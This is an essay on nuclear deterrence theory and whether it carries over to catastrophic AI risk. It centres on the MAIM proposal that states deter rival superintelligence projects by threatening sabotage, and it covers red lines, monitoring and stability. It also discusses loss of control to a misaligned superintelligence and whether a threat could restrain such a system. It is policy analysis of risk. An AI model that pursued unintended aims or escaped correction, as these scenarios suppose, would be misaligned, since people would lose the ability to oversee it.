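# Deterrence and catastrophic AI risk: whether the nuclear model carries over

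## How nuclear deterrence works and what it requires

Deterrence means persuading someone not to act by making the act look worse to them than leaving things as they are. Police and parents practice it, but most of the theory dates from the two decades after 1945, when American strategists asked what use a nuclear arsenal was if using it might ruin the country that owned it. They concluded that it was valuable mainly as a threat. They reasoned that Soviet leaders would leave the United States and its allies alone as long as they expected an attack to do them more harm than good.

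Researchers who worry about catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) have since borrowed the idea. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and an AI is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. The most feared route to loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system, is a misaligned superintelligence. Some of these researchers hope that threats could keep a rival government from building one. Others have asked whether a threat could restrain the system itself. Both ideas rest on an understanding of what made nuclear threats work, to the extent that they did.

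### The arithmetic of a threat

A would-be attacker chooses between acting and leaving things alone. Call *s* the chance that the act succeeds and *G* the gain if it does. Call *r* the chance that the other side carries out its threat, *L* the loss if it does, and *N* the value of not acting. The actor acts when

*s·G − r·L > N*

This is a simple version of what political scientists call rational deterrence theory, with an added term for the value of not acting. All five quantities are the actor's own estimates, so a bluff raises *r* a lot if the actor believes it, while a threat the actor has never heard of doesn't raise it at all.

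Suppose *G* = 100, *s* = 0.6, *L* = 200 and *N* = 0, which are invented numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. If the actor puts the chance of retaliation, *r*, at 0.9, it expects to gain 60 and lose 180, a net of −120, so it refrains. It would act if *r* fell below 0.3, because the expected loss would then be less than 60. A fairly unreliable threat can therefore still deter if the loss is heavy enough.

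Motive matters just as much. An actor that values the prize at 400 instead of 100 expects to gain 240, so it goes ahead despite the same 0.9 threat. The World Economic Forum's *The keys to preventing conflict between countries* (2018), which is about aggression between states, also treats the aggressor's motives as the first and in some ways the decisive variable. It says that weakly motivated aggressors are easy to deter.

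Real governments do not multiply probabilities by payoffs this neatly. *Refining MAIM* (2025) examines a proposal that states deter one another's AI projects by threatening sabotage. The essay, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, notes that states are often averse to risk, so a high chance of losing an enormous investment might stop a leader even where the expected value favors the gamble. Fear or ambition could also make a leader gamble when the expected value is against it. The inequality is a rough guide to whether each factor makes the gamble more or less likely, and its totals are not predictions.

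### Punishment and denial

Deterrence by punishment threatens a loss after the act, even if the act succeeds, which raises *r·L*. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, which lowers *s*. MIRI's examples are economic sanctions in response to an invasion (punishment) and weapons for a threatened ally (denial). *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment*, by the economist Keisuke Nakao (2019), distinguishes the two by what they damage. Denial disrupts the aggressor's military forces ("guns"), which improves the odds of defeating the attack. Punishment damages what the aggressor's civilians value ("butter"), which increases the aggressor's losses from attacking.

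A single army can do some of each. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling separates resistance that can stop an invader from resistance that can only make winning painful. He uses the fifteenth-century Swiss to show how effective the second kind can be. They earned a reputation by the way they lost battles as well as by the way they won them, and this made their neighbors reluctant to fight them. In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), Glenn Snyder set out to bring the two ideas in his title into one framework and give planners criteria for balancing them.

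With the same invented numbers but a weak threat of punishment, where *r* is 0.2, the actor expects to gain 60 and lose 40, so it acts. If the defender adds denial, with fortifications that cut *s* from 0.6 to 0.3, the expected gain drops to 30. That is less than the expected loss, so the actor is deterred.

If denial is used without any punishment, so that *N* is zero, any chance of success above zero makes the attempt worthwhile, unless the attempt itself has some downside. MIRI draws on *Understanding Deterrence*, by Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, a research institute with long ties to the US military, to reach a similar view. Strategists often regard credible denial as more stable than punishment and less likely to cause escalation, but it may not deter strongly enough unless it makes failure almost certain.

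### Compellence and assurance

Schelling proposed the word "compellence" for a threat meant to make someone do something, as distinct from deterrence, which is meant to keep them from starting. The two differ in who has to move first. A driver who parks across a road leaves the decision to collide to whoever is coming. A driver who wants a parked car out of the way has to drive at it so fast that only the other driver can prevent the crash, which is much harder to arrange. A deterrent threat can also stand indefinitely, as the person making it would prefer, while a compellent threat needs a deadline. What a compellent threat demands can also be unclear, since "go back" leaves open how far, whereas "stop where you are" is a clear instruction.

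In Cuba in 1962, deterrence turned into compellence. The United States had warned the Soviet Union against installing weapons on the island. In Schelling's reading, some part of the warning was unclear or unconvincing, and the Soviets installed missiles anyway. The missiles would then stay in place unless President Kennedy acted. Schelling adds that a threat to make an opponent stop something it is already doing is much like compellence. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to deter AI development, since developers are already well into the work that such a threat would target.

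A threat deters only if the actor believes the accompanying assurance, stated or implied, that it will not be harmed if it holds back. "One more step and I shoot" gives a man no reason to stop if he expects to be shot either way. Assurance raises *N*. With the weak threat above (*r* = 0.2, *s* = 0.6), acting is worth 20 to the actor. If the actor comes to value a secure peace at 30, it holds back, even though the threat and the odds have not changed.

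More alarmingly, deterrence can fail even when the threat is strong, if the actor expects to be attacked anyway. With *r* back at 0.9, acting is still worth −120, but if the actor believes the other side will attack no matter what, waiting is worth −150, so the actor strikes. Writing about surprise attack, Schelling argued that an enemy who expects an attack anyway has more reason to do what the threat was supposed to prevent, and to do it sooner. Such cases may not be unusual. According to the World Economic Forum, large-scale aggression tends to be a last resort driven by intense fear more than an opportunistic grab, and a defender who leaves an adversary no way out will not sustain deterrence for long.

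### Striking second

By the late 1950s, many statesmen and commentators believed that nuclear weapons on both sides had made general war nearly impossible. They often repeated J. Robert Oppenheimer's comparison of the two powers to scorpions in a bottle. Albert Wohlstetter, in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958), written at RAND, thought this view complacent. Two arsenals do not deter each other if one side can destroy the other's before it can be launched. To deter an attack, a country must be able to retaliate after absorbing one, which strategists now call a second-strike capability.

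A journalist had claimed that ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles, since only an insane adventurer would risk even that much retaliation. Wohlstetter replied that the bombers would almost certainly never reach their targets. Even if each one were kept at a separate site, in a shelter strong enough to survive anywhere outside the bomb crater, its chance of surviving the attack on it would be around one in a million. Any planes that happened to be in the air would do little damage. In terms of the inequality, *L* stays as large as ever, but *r* falls to almost zero, so attacking becomes worthwhile.

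When a force is vulnerable, *r* depends on *s*, because the better the first strike goes, the less the victim has left to retaliate with. With a second-strike capability, *r* no longer depends on *s*. If *s* is 1, so that the attack is certain to succeed, and *r* stays at 0.9, the attacker gains 100 but expects to lose 180, and still ends at −80. Kennedy called for this capability in his 1961 budget message, which the U.S. Naval Institute (1964) quotes. He said that enough American forces had to survive a first strike, get through Soviet defenses and inflict an unacceptable loss, and that any potential aggressor had to know this.

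Keeping *r* that high takes a lot of work. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force:

- It has to operate through years of peace at a bearable cost and without accidents or false alarms.
- It has to survive the enemy's attack.
- Someone has to make the decision to retaliate and communicate it.
- The weapons have to reach enemy territory with enough fuel to finish the mission.
- They have to penetrate fighters and surface-to-air missiles.
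- They have to destroy their targets in spite of shelters, dispersal and evacuation.

A force can be fairly reliable at every hurdle and still fail to deter, because it has to clear all six. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the hurdles are independent, so the chances multiply. With a 90 percent chance at each hurdle, the force clears all six about 53 percent of the time, which is still enough to deter in the worked example. At 80 percent per hurdle, the figure drops to about 26 percent, which is below the threshold of 0.3, so the attacker goes ahead.

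Wohlstetter also complained that Western analysts kept assuming an attacker would send his bombers over the Arctic in a mass and give plenty of warning. A sensible attacker would study the six hurdles and choose the moment when the defender was weakest. The defenders sometimes misjudged their own forces too. Many people believed that a third of America's strategic bombers were in the air and ready for combat at any time. Congressional hearings in 1956 put the average at about 4 percent of the hours in a month, including planes without bombs.

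Two nuclear powers are in a condition of mutual assured destruction (MAD) when each can destroy the other even after being struck first. This can be true without either side wanting it or signing an agreement. Each side faces the −80 in the example, whichever strikes first.

### Making the threat believable

Surviving weapons account for only part of *r*. The rest is the will to use them, which is the main subject of the early pages of Schelling's *The Art of Commitment*. A promise to fight a ruinous war for another country is hard to believe even when it is sincere. Schelling remarks that nobody doubted American troops would defend California, but he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France.

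One remedy is to give up the option of backing out. An army that burns the bridge behind it no longer has to persuade anyone that it will stand and fight. Another is a reputation for recklessness. Schelling's example is a chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, whom the London police leave alone because he carries explosives in his pocket and they believe he would set them off, even though the explosion would kill him too. Schelling doubted that a government with a reputation for responsibility could make itself seem that reckless, or should want to. He also noted that threats of every kind fail against someone who cannot hear them, cannot understand them or cannot control himself.

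The opponent must also know which act or threshold, called a red line, would trigger the response. An opponent can erode a red line through "salami tactics", a series of steps each too small to justify the threatened punishment. Schelling gives the example of a child told not to go in the water. The child sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little, and before long his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. These tactics do not always work, because a defender who sometimes reacts without warning makes such small steps less inviting.

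### Seven conditions

NSI's *What Deters and Why* (2018) reports a talk in which Mazarr named twelve variables that govern whether deterrence succeeds. He grouped them under three questions: how motivated the aggressor is, how clear the defender is about what it wants to prevent and what it would do in response, and whether the aggressor finds the threats credible and intimidating. MIRI drew on his work, among others', for a checklist of its own to use on AI. It has seven conditions:

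1. The target cannot take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterrer can monitor the red line.
3. The deterrer can communicate the red line clearly.
4. The deterrer's capability is credible.
5. The deterrer's will is credible.
6. The threatened loss outweighs what the target stands to gain.
7. The target responds to costs and benefits.

Most items on the list concern *r*. If a target can reach its goal without crossing the line, or can cross it unseen, then *r* is close to zero however many weapons the deterrer owns. A line that the target never understood has no deterrent effect either. Comparing loss with gain means working out the inequality itself. Responsiveness to costs and benefits is more basic, because without it the inequality does not describe the target. MIRI requires only that the target weigh consequences when it decides, not that it be perfectly rational.

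The list may be too strict about clarity. MIRI's own example is American policy toward Taiwan, where the red line is implicit and the official posture is "strategic ambiguity," and Schelling thought that Eisenhower and his secretary of state had been deliberately vague about Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese coast. The list also has no condition for assurance, which looks like a more serious gap. Schelling held that any coercive threat requires assurance, but MIRI mentions assurances and inducements only at the end of its essay, as a subject for further research. A deterrer could meet all seven conditions and still provoke the attack it meant to prevent, if the target thought that holding back would not save it.

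### Whether nuclear deterrence worked

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other. Scholars disagree about how much deterrence contributed to that.

Scholars whom the political scientist Frank Zagare calls structural deterrence theorists, with Kenneth Waltz as the leading example, hold that rough parity between two powers, combined with a high enough cost of war, all but guarantees peace. According to Zagare, balance-of-power theorists had believed that parity kept the peace. As evidence mounted that both world wars had taken place under parity, theorists added the cost of war as a new variable to explain away the discrepancy.

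Other scholars deny that deterrence kept the peace, and they are hard to answer because the Cold War would have looked much the same if the threats had done nothing. Perhaps Soviet leaders never much wanted to attack, so *G* was small. Perhaps the postwar settlement suited them well enough that *N* was high. In either case, the inequality favors peace even when *r* is zero. The United States and the Soviet Union had just been through the Second World War, and would have known how destructive another would be even without hydrogen bombs.

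Deterrence also does not prevent a war that nobody chose. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* warned that war might come by miscalculation even if the United States could deter a deliberate attack with high confidence, and that changes in weapons technology might remove the deterrent. In September 1983, Soviet early-warning equipment reported American missile launches that had not happened. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and told his superiors so. A different officer might have reported it as real, and it is hard to say what would have followed.

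There is only one nuclear history, and it includes alarms like that, so it can't show whether deterrence worked or the world was lucky. It is better evidence that deterrence is compatible with a long peace than that deterrence produced one. The theory still helps explain what a threat would need in order to work, and that explanation is more useful for thinking about AI than the historical record is.

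### Three targets

Anyone who applies the nuclear model to AI has to say whom the threat is meant to deter. A rival state building dangerous AI is the closest match to a Cold War opponent, because it has leaders who can hear a threat and a great deal to lose. Under the best-known proposal, governments would threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects.

Deterrence is harder when nobody can identify the attacker, who might be a state, a criminal group or one person using AI to do damage that once took an army. Punishment requires attribution, which means establishing who carried out an attack, so an attacker who expects to stay anonymous can set *r* near zero.

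An AI system with its own aims is the most unusual target. It has no cities or population to threaten, so a deterrer would have to find out what could stand in for *L* and whether the system weighs threats at all.

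## Threatening to sabotage a rival state's AI project

The best-known attempt to apply the nuclear model to rival governments is *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025). It describes what its authors call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which a state that makes an aggressive bid for dominance through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They hope this expectation will keep states from making the bid. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who headed the data company Scale AI at the time, is now Meta's chief AI officer.

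The paper makes both a forecast and a recommendation, so its readers have sometimes argued about different claims without realizing it. Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, separates the two in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. He describes the forecast as the claim that fear of sabotage will stop any one country from developing superintelligence alone, and the recommendation as the claim that governments should accept this standoff and try to make it safer. Someone could believe the forecast and still think the standoff is a terrible idea.

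### Why rivals would fear both success and failure

Suppose an American project is close to building superintelligence and China is watching. (The roles could be reversed, or Russia could be the one watching.) If the project works and American officials keep control of it, China faces a rival that may soon have weapons good enough to cancel its nuclear deterrent. If they lose control, China and everyone else face a misaligned superintelligence. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang conclude that Chinese leaders would not wait for either outcome.

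The first fear depends on a large gap between the leader and the runner-up, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt there will be one. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, they put China only about six months behind the United States as of 2025, and say it could probably steal American models if it fell further back. MAIM's defenders answer that a short lead could grow very quickly through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds the next. A recursion would also give a rival a second reason for fear. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that it is a plausible way to lose control of AI, because people would be supervising very little of the process.

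Even so, nuclear weapons might reduce the first fear. Delaney notes that governments can keep nuclear command systems off outside networks, and that an attempt to disable a whole arsenal might still leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. A country with that many warheads is not at anyone's mercy, so the gain from winning (*G* in the previous section's inequality) would be smaller than an ambitious leader hopes, and rivals would have less reason to interfere.

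Hendrycks and Khoja think Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully. Delaney explains that a state that has become unbeatable no longer faces the pressures that normally make governments keep their word. He considers whether the United States could address this by writing into the rules governing its AI that the system must not help overthrow foreign governments, and must block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. He suspects that Washington would not want to accept such strict limits.

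### From espionage to strikes on data centers

The threatened response escalates in steps, each more damaging and more visible than the last. It starts with espionage and covert sabotage, then moves to open cyberattacks, physical strikes on data centers, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. According to MIRI, escalating in steps gives the target several chances to back down and lets the saboteur, who can't be sure the milder steps will work, try them before deciding on anything worse.

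States have sabotaged rivals' weapons programs before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which suggests that a regime of threatened sabotage may be the default, cites the Allies' sabotage of Germany's nuclear program in the Second World War, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. These cases are good evidence that governments will sabotage a program that frightens them, but weaker evidence that sabotage makes the target give up, since North Korea now has nuclear weapons. Also, none of the three targets could have retaliated with the kind of nuclear strike that China or the United States could launch.

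Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose several measures to keep such a standoff from turning into a war. One is to build large data centers in remote places, so that an attack on a project would not kill people in a city. Another is to leave the projects vulnerable. They compare this to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that neither could hope to escape retaliation. They also propose mutual inspections, which they compare to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members let one another fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory. AI systems might do some of the inspecting, because they could report whether a data center was following the rules without revealing its owner's secrets.

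### Acting before the project is finished

Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to sabotage a project while it is still under way. Hendrycks and Khoja concede this, calling MAIM preemption and comparing it with American efforts against Iran's nuclear program. While a nuclear threat raises *r·L*, the expected loss after the act, MAIM mainly lowers *s*, the chance that the act succeeds, so most of it is deterrence by denial.

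Wildeford and Delaney compared MAIM with mutual assured destruction (MAD) on seven features that make MAD work, such as an unmistakable trigger and a retaliatory strike that is almost sure to get through. They found that MAIM lacked four of them and were unsure about the other three. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAD is the wrong standard. They argue that a saboteur does not need weapons that can survive a first strike, because it acts without waiting to be attacked. They also argue that the threat can deter without attribution, because a government that expects its project to fail has a reason not to start it, whoever the saboteur might be.

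The reply seems right, but preemption has its own problems. A country that sabotages an AI project is acting on an estimate of what the unfinished project will become, whereas a country that retaliates after a nuclear attack knows the attack has happened. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND warn that a government with poor intelligence could attack too early and set off an escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja agree about the danger but say it comes from the race itself and would exist even if nobody had written about MAIM. That is a reasonable defense of MAIM as a forecast, but the recommendation needs more defense because governments that follow it would be preparing such attacks on purpose.

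The saboteur also has to act first, in peacetime, against a country that has not yet harmed anyone. AI companies are already at work, so the saboteur is partly demanding that they stop, which is close to what Schelling called compellence.

### Red lines that progress can creep past

Three of MIRI's seven conditions concern the red line. The target must be unable to get around it, and the deterrer must be able to explain it and monitor whether it is crossed. Asked for an example of a red line, Hendrycks gave thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He said this recursion would probably take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it.

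MIRI thinks that line is about as late as it could be. The gap between an acceptable use, such as AI systems that write software on their own, and a decisive weapon might be very small, and a recursion might close it in weeks or even days. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put months to years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. If those projections prove wrong, they say, the inspections that MAIM calls for could support an earlier line with more room for error.

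The more awkward problem is that AI research becomes automated gradually. AI tools take over a little more of the work with each new model, and a rival never sees a single step big enough to justify an attack. The nuclear literature calls this problem "salami tactics", but here it can arise without anyone cheating. A company that only wanted to sell better programming tools would still move toward automated research.

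MAIM's defenders reply that a deterrent can work without an exact line. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that American generals have suggested they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. The generals never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the US power grid. Delaney argues similarly that although it is unclear what a Russian drone would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would ever shoot. Sabotage can also mark the line, since the target can learn from a minor attack that it has gone too far while there is still time to negotiate.

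These examples show that vague threats can deter, but they make MAIM look a little stronger than it is. Attacking a power grid or flying a drone across a border is a distinct act that somebody has to order, and a country loses nothing by avoiding either. By contrast, a vague threat against AI projects has to discourage work that makes companies money at every step toward the line and that many people regard as ordinary business.

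### Watching from abroad

Even a perfect red line would be useless if nobody could see a rival cross it. This is Jason Ross Arnold's central criticism in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He argues that MAIM depends on states observing one another's progress toward superintelligence, and that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. A sudden jump in capability could also catch a rival unprepared. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* treats this as one of the first limits of the nuclear analogy, because people tend to assume that great powers will recognize the critical threshold before anyone reaches it.

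Foreign spies would have to judge an AI project's progress secondhand, and MIRI lists reasons why even its developers can misjudge it. New models improve at many kinds of task at once, so a project aimed at better programming also produces a better AI researcher. Developers have not been able to predict how good their next model will be at a particular task, such as finding software vulnerabilities. And a finished model can keep improving as people find better ways to train it further or connect it to tools.

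Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about spying. They say that intelligence agencies need little excuse to watch foreign AI projects and that security at most AI companies is remarkably lax. Frontier AI also needs enormous data centers, which give off a lot of heat and are hard to bury. Delaney agrees that American companies probably can't keep China from following their technical work, but he cautions that knowing what a rival has built is much easier than knowing how it will affect the balance of power. He also reports that influential people in China are more skeptical than their American counterparts that today's methods will lead to superintelligence, so they might watch the right project closely and still miss its importance.

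The paper proposes using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, which would provide better information. MIRI calls this circular because a state would be threatening to punish rivals for crossing a line that it couldn't monitor until the threat had already secured inspections. To avoid this problem, the state would have to threaten something else, such as assets unconnected with dangerous AI, and MIRI thinks other states would resist that as blackmail.

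The circle may not be complete, because ordinary espionage gives states something to start with. But if that espionage depends on poor security, MAIM gives governments a reason to keep security poor. Delaney lists forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity among the policies a supporter might favor, so that rivals can see into a project and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. This conflicts with a company's need to keep its models away from criminals, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want.

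### AI compared with fissile material

Nuclear inspectors have an advantage here because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce, hard to make and possible to weigh. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as the rough amount at which it can no longer rule out a bomb. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest treating advanced AI chips similarly, as the physical ingredient that governments can track.

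The nuclear comparison works fairly well for AI chips. Few companies can make the best ones, and Hendrycks and Khoja say the supply chain is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years. The most worrying uses of chips require large numbers of them, in buildings that are difficult to hide.

It is harder to tell what chips are for than what enriched uranium is for. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5 percent, while weapons typically use around 90 percent, so the enrichment level is a good indication of purpose. A data center training a dangerous model can contain the same chips as one that answers customers' questions. The number of chips is also a less reliable measure of capability, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of the same number, whereas 25 kilograms of uranium-235 will still be enough for about one bomb next year. And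 once a model exists, it is a file that a thief can copy without the owner losing anything.

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defense think tank, takes the criticism further. It says that Washington and Beijing, in the AI plans they published in July 2025, both mistakenly treated AI as a class of weapons that governments can count and cap. The institute sees AI as a general-purpose capability and the competition as one over industrial inputs. This does not quite refute the case for monitoring chips, since chips are one of those inputs. A rival could use a chip count to estimate the maximum size of a training run, but not to tell how close that run was to superintelligence.

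MIRI's proposal would draw the red line earlier, at the physical ingredients of AI, either the most advanced chip factories or the concentration of chips in large data centers. Rivals could see from abroad if a country crossed this line, and the country would have to cross it well before it had anything dangerous. But the line would prevent all advanced AI, including the useful kinds, whereas MAIM was meant to let ordinary development continue.

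### Sabotage that only delays

Two more of MIRI's conditions are that the deterrer can carry out its threat and that the damage would be enough. MIRI doubts the first. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they might notice interference early and go back to a saved copy. The Stuxnet worm, the best-known act of sabotage against Iran's nuclear program, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have. Chips in many buildings, with different designs and owners, would be harder to reach. MIRI's author had also seen the United States and China sabotage each other in tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis. The sabotage slowed both projects but never halted AI development, though he admits that the sample is limited.

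With the previous section's figures (*G* at 100 and *s* at 0.6), a threat of sabotage that cuts *s* to 0.1 lowers the expected gain from 60 to 10. If refraining is worth nothing and the attempt is free, the state still tries. But the attempt isn't free, and if it costs 20, the state expects to lose 10 and holds back. If its leaders value dominance at 400, however, the expected gain is 40, and they go ahead because they still expect to gain 20 after the cost.

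Hendrycks and Khoja have more confidence in sabotage. They say that today's AI projects are easy targets, and that protecting them would take a lot of time and effort and make them less competitive. A delay also matters more in a race. Delaney notes that a country might catch up while its rival rebuilt, and the rival would then lose its lead. Saboteurs could also claim to have tampered with a model, and even if the claim were false, the model's owners might hesitate to trust it with military work. It is less clear that any of this would discourage a government that expected its rival to be just as badly damaged.

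### When stopping costs as much as sabotage

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that even if sabotage always worked, threatening it would give a state little reason to stop its AI program voluntarily. The state would lose essentially the same thing whether it gave up the program or had it sabotaged, so it may as well continue and see whether the sabotage happens.

In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a government that holds back keeps its cities. MAIM could have a similar effect if sabotage would destroy something valuable that a complying state would keep. Suppose that a country's ordinary commercial AI is worth 30, that succeeding in the race would add 100, and that an attack on its data centers would destroy the commercial AI along with the dangerous project. Holding back is then worth 30, while racing with a 0.1 chance of success is worth 0.1 × 130, or 13, so the country holds back. If the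 sabotage destroyed only the dangerous project, racing would be worth 30 + (0.1 × 100), or 40, and the country would race. By this arithmetic, precise sabotage is a weaker deterrent, although it is safer for bystanders.

MAIM then depends on whether a country can keep ordinary AI while giving up the dangerous kind. *Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, says it can. MIRI is skeptical because frontier models tend to improve at everything together, which also makes red lines hard to draw.

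Hendrycks and Khoja respond that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. They argue that rivals can tie the worst threats to the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, to push the state toward safer ones. The state would also have to spend heavily on protection, which would leave less for research. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know that it was determined to race. Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe that a state expecting such a response would keep racing anyway.

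They may be right about that last part, but the "robust response" they describe eventually escalates to punishment, which is a different threat. Even a weak threat of punishment makes a big difference in the example. With *s* at 0.1, a 0.2 chance of a loss of 200 turns the expected gain of 10 into a loss of 30. MIRI reaches the same conclusion and finds it alarming, because such punishment means one nuclear power attacking another's targets outside AI.

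### Whether a government would go through with it

A state considering sabotage also has to consider retaliation. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney point out that China would weigh this before attacking an American data center, and might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. Custom is another obstacle, because governments regard training an AI model as normal and firing missiles at civilian buildings as an act of war. MAIM depends on their seeing the training, too, as close to an act of war.

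Hendrycks and Khoja reply that customs change when the stakes change, and that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They see a bid for total dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defense. The previous section's point about assurance supports their argument. An actor that expects disaster if it waits may act even when acting is very dangerous, so a government that believed it was about to lose its independence could well carry out the threat. But it would have to be very confident of this, even though nobody has seen the technology's effects.

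Of MIRI's conditions, rival states come closest to meeting the last, that the target respond to costs and benefits, and their leaders' aversion to risk counts in MAIM's favor. But private companies do most of the AI development in the United States, and MIRI suspects that the government might let them continue for fear of losing its chance to win. Delaney adds that politicians could present any concession to China as weakness. To avoid this, he suggests that Washington slow down and say it is doing so because of its own safety concerns.

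### Whether mutual restraint could last

Some critics doubt that a standoff of this kind would ever become stable. MIRI calls it "highly unstable", since neither the United States nor China seems content to accept second place. A simple game helps show what would have to be true for the standoff to hold. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the choice as people who favor racing see it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the best humans in every kind of thinking.) The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

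| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get a payoff of 2, although both would have got 3 if neither had raced.

Now suppose that a state that holds back can sabotage one that races, with a chance *p* of success, and that success leaves both with 2. Racing against a cautious rival is now worth 4 − 2*p*. That is less than 3 if *p* is above one half, so two cautious states have no reason to change course. But if the other side is already racing, holding back is worth only 2*p*, which is less than 2 unless sabotage is certain to work. The game therefore has two stable outcomes: both hold back, or both race. A good enough threat can keep a peace that already exists, but it doesn't get two racing states to stop. (The exact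 figure of one half means little, because the payoffs express only an order of preference.)

The result is less comforting once surveillance has a cost. If both sides reliably hold back, each will be tempted to spend less on watching the other, and once the watching lapses, racing becomes advantageous again. Games of this type are stable only with some cheating and some checking. In MIRI's tabletop exercises, play settled into a pattern in which both countries kept developing AI and sabotaging each other.

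Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the table misdescribes the real choice. In their view, racing is much worse for the racer than 2 or 4 suggests, because it raises the risk of a preventive war and of losing control of the AI. Leaders who agreed would have a reason to hold back even without a threat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that carefully designed deterrence might help alongside cooperation, but warn that MAIM would become dangerously unstable if covert sabotage stopped working, because a state that wanted to stop its rival could then only attack openly.

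Other researchers at RAND would rather reduce what a country gains by winning the race. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, draw on the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry and want the United States to become resilient enough to ride out a rival's breakthrough. Their strategy is arguably closer to a second-strike capability than MAIM is, because a country that can absorb the shock has less need to attack early, and its rival has less to gain from coming first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, likewise proposes restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Neither proposal would do much against a superintelligence that nobody controlled.

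### Delaney's estimate

Delaney is one of the few people to put numbers on the forecast. He breaks it into three premises, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
- If so, China will carry out sabotage that delays American AI development by at least six months (about 60 percent).
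- If both are true, the United States will back down instead of risking a world war (about 60 percent).

Multiplied together, these probabilities come to about 25 percent. Delaney describes that as the chance that the whole dynamic slows AI development by at least six months, and quite possibly by much longer. The estimate does not cover whether the standoff would last or keep anyone safe. Delaney says that whether it could hold for years depends on verification.

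The 25 percent is the chance that the delay happens and the United States then gives way, which differs somewhat from what the description suggests. The second premise already includes a six-month delay, and the first two premises alone give 42 percent. The figure also leaves out the case in which deterrence works best, where American leaders foresee the sabotage and never race. Delaney mentions that possibility but doesn't give it its own probability. His result is also sensitive to small changes in the premises' probabilities. Adding ten points to each would make it about 39 percent, and subtracting ten points from each would make it 15 percent.

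Delaney takes no position on whether MAIM would be good. He thinks it depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe without extra time, and how much one minds sharing the future with China. Someone who thinks safety is nearly hopeless without a long pause might accept a lot of risk to get one.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have meanwhile begun talks with more modest aims. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), American officials made an earlier attempt in Switzerland in 2024, hoping to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese delegation treated the subject as academic and turned to export controls. This matters for MAIM because half of its case depends on rivals fearing a loss of control. Later that year, both countries agreed to keep AI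 out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in talks revived in the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model, which officials saw as an unprecedented cyberweapon, alarmed both governments.

In September 2026, after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the US and China announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House and Chinese State Council versions, which match closely except that the White House calls AI "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for it. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

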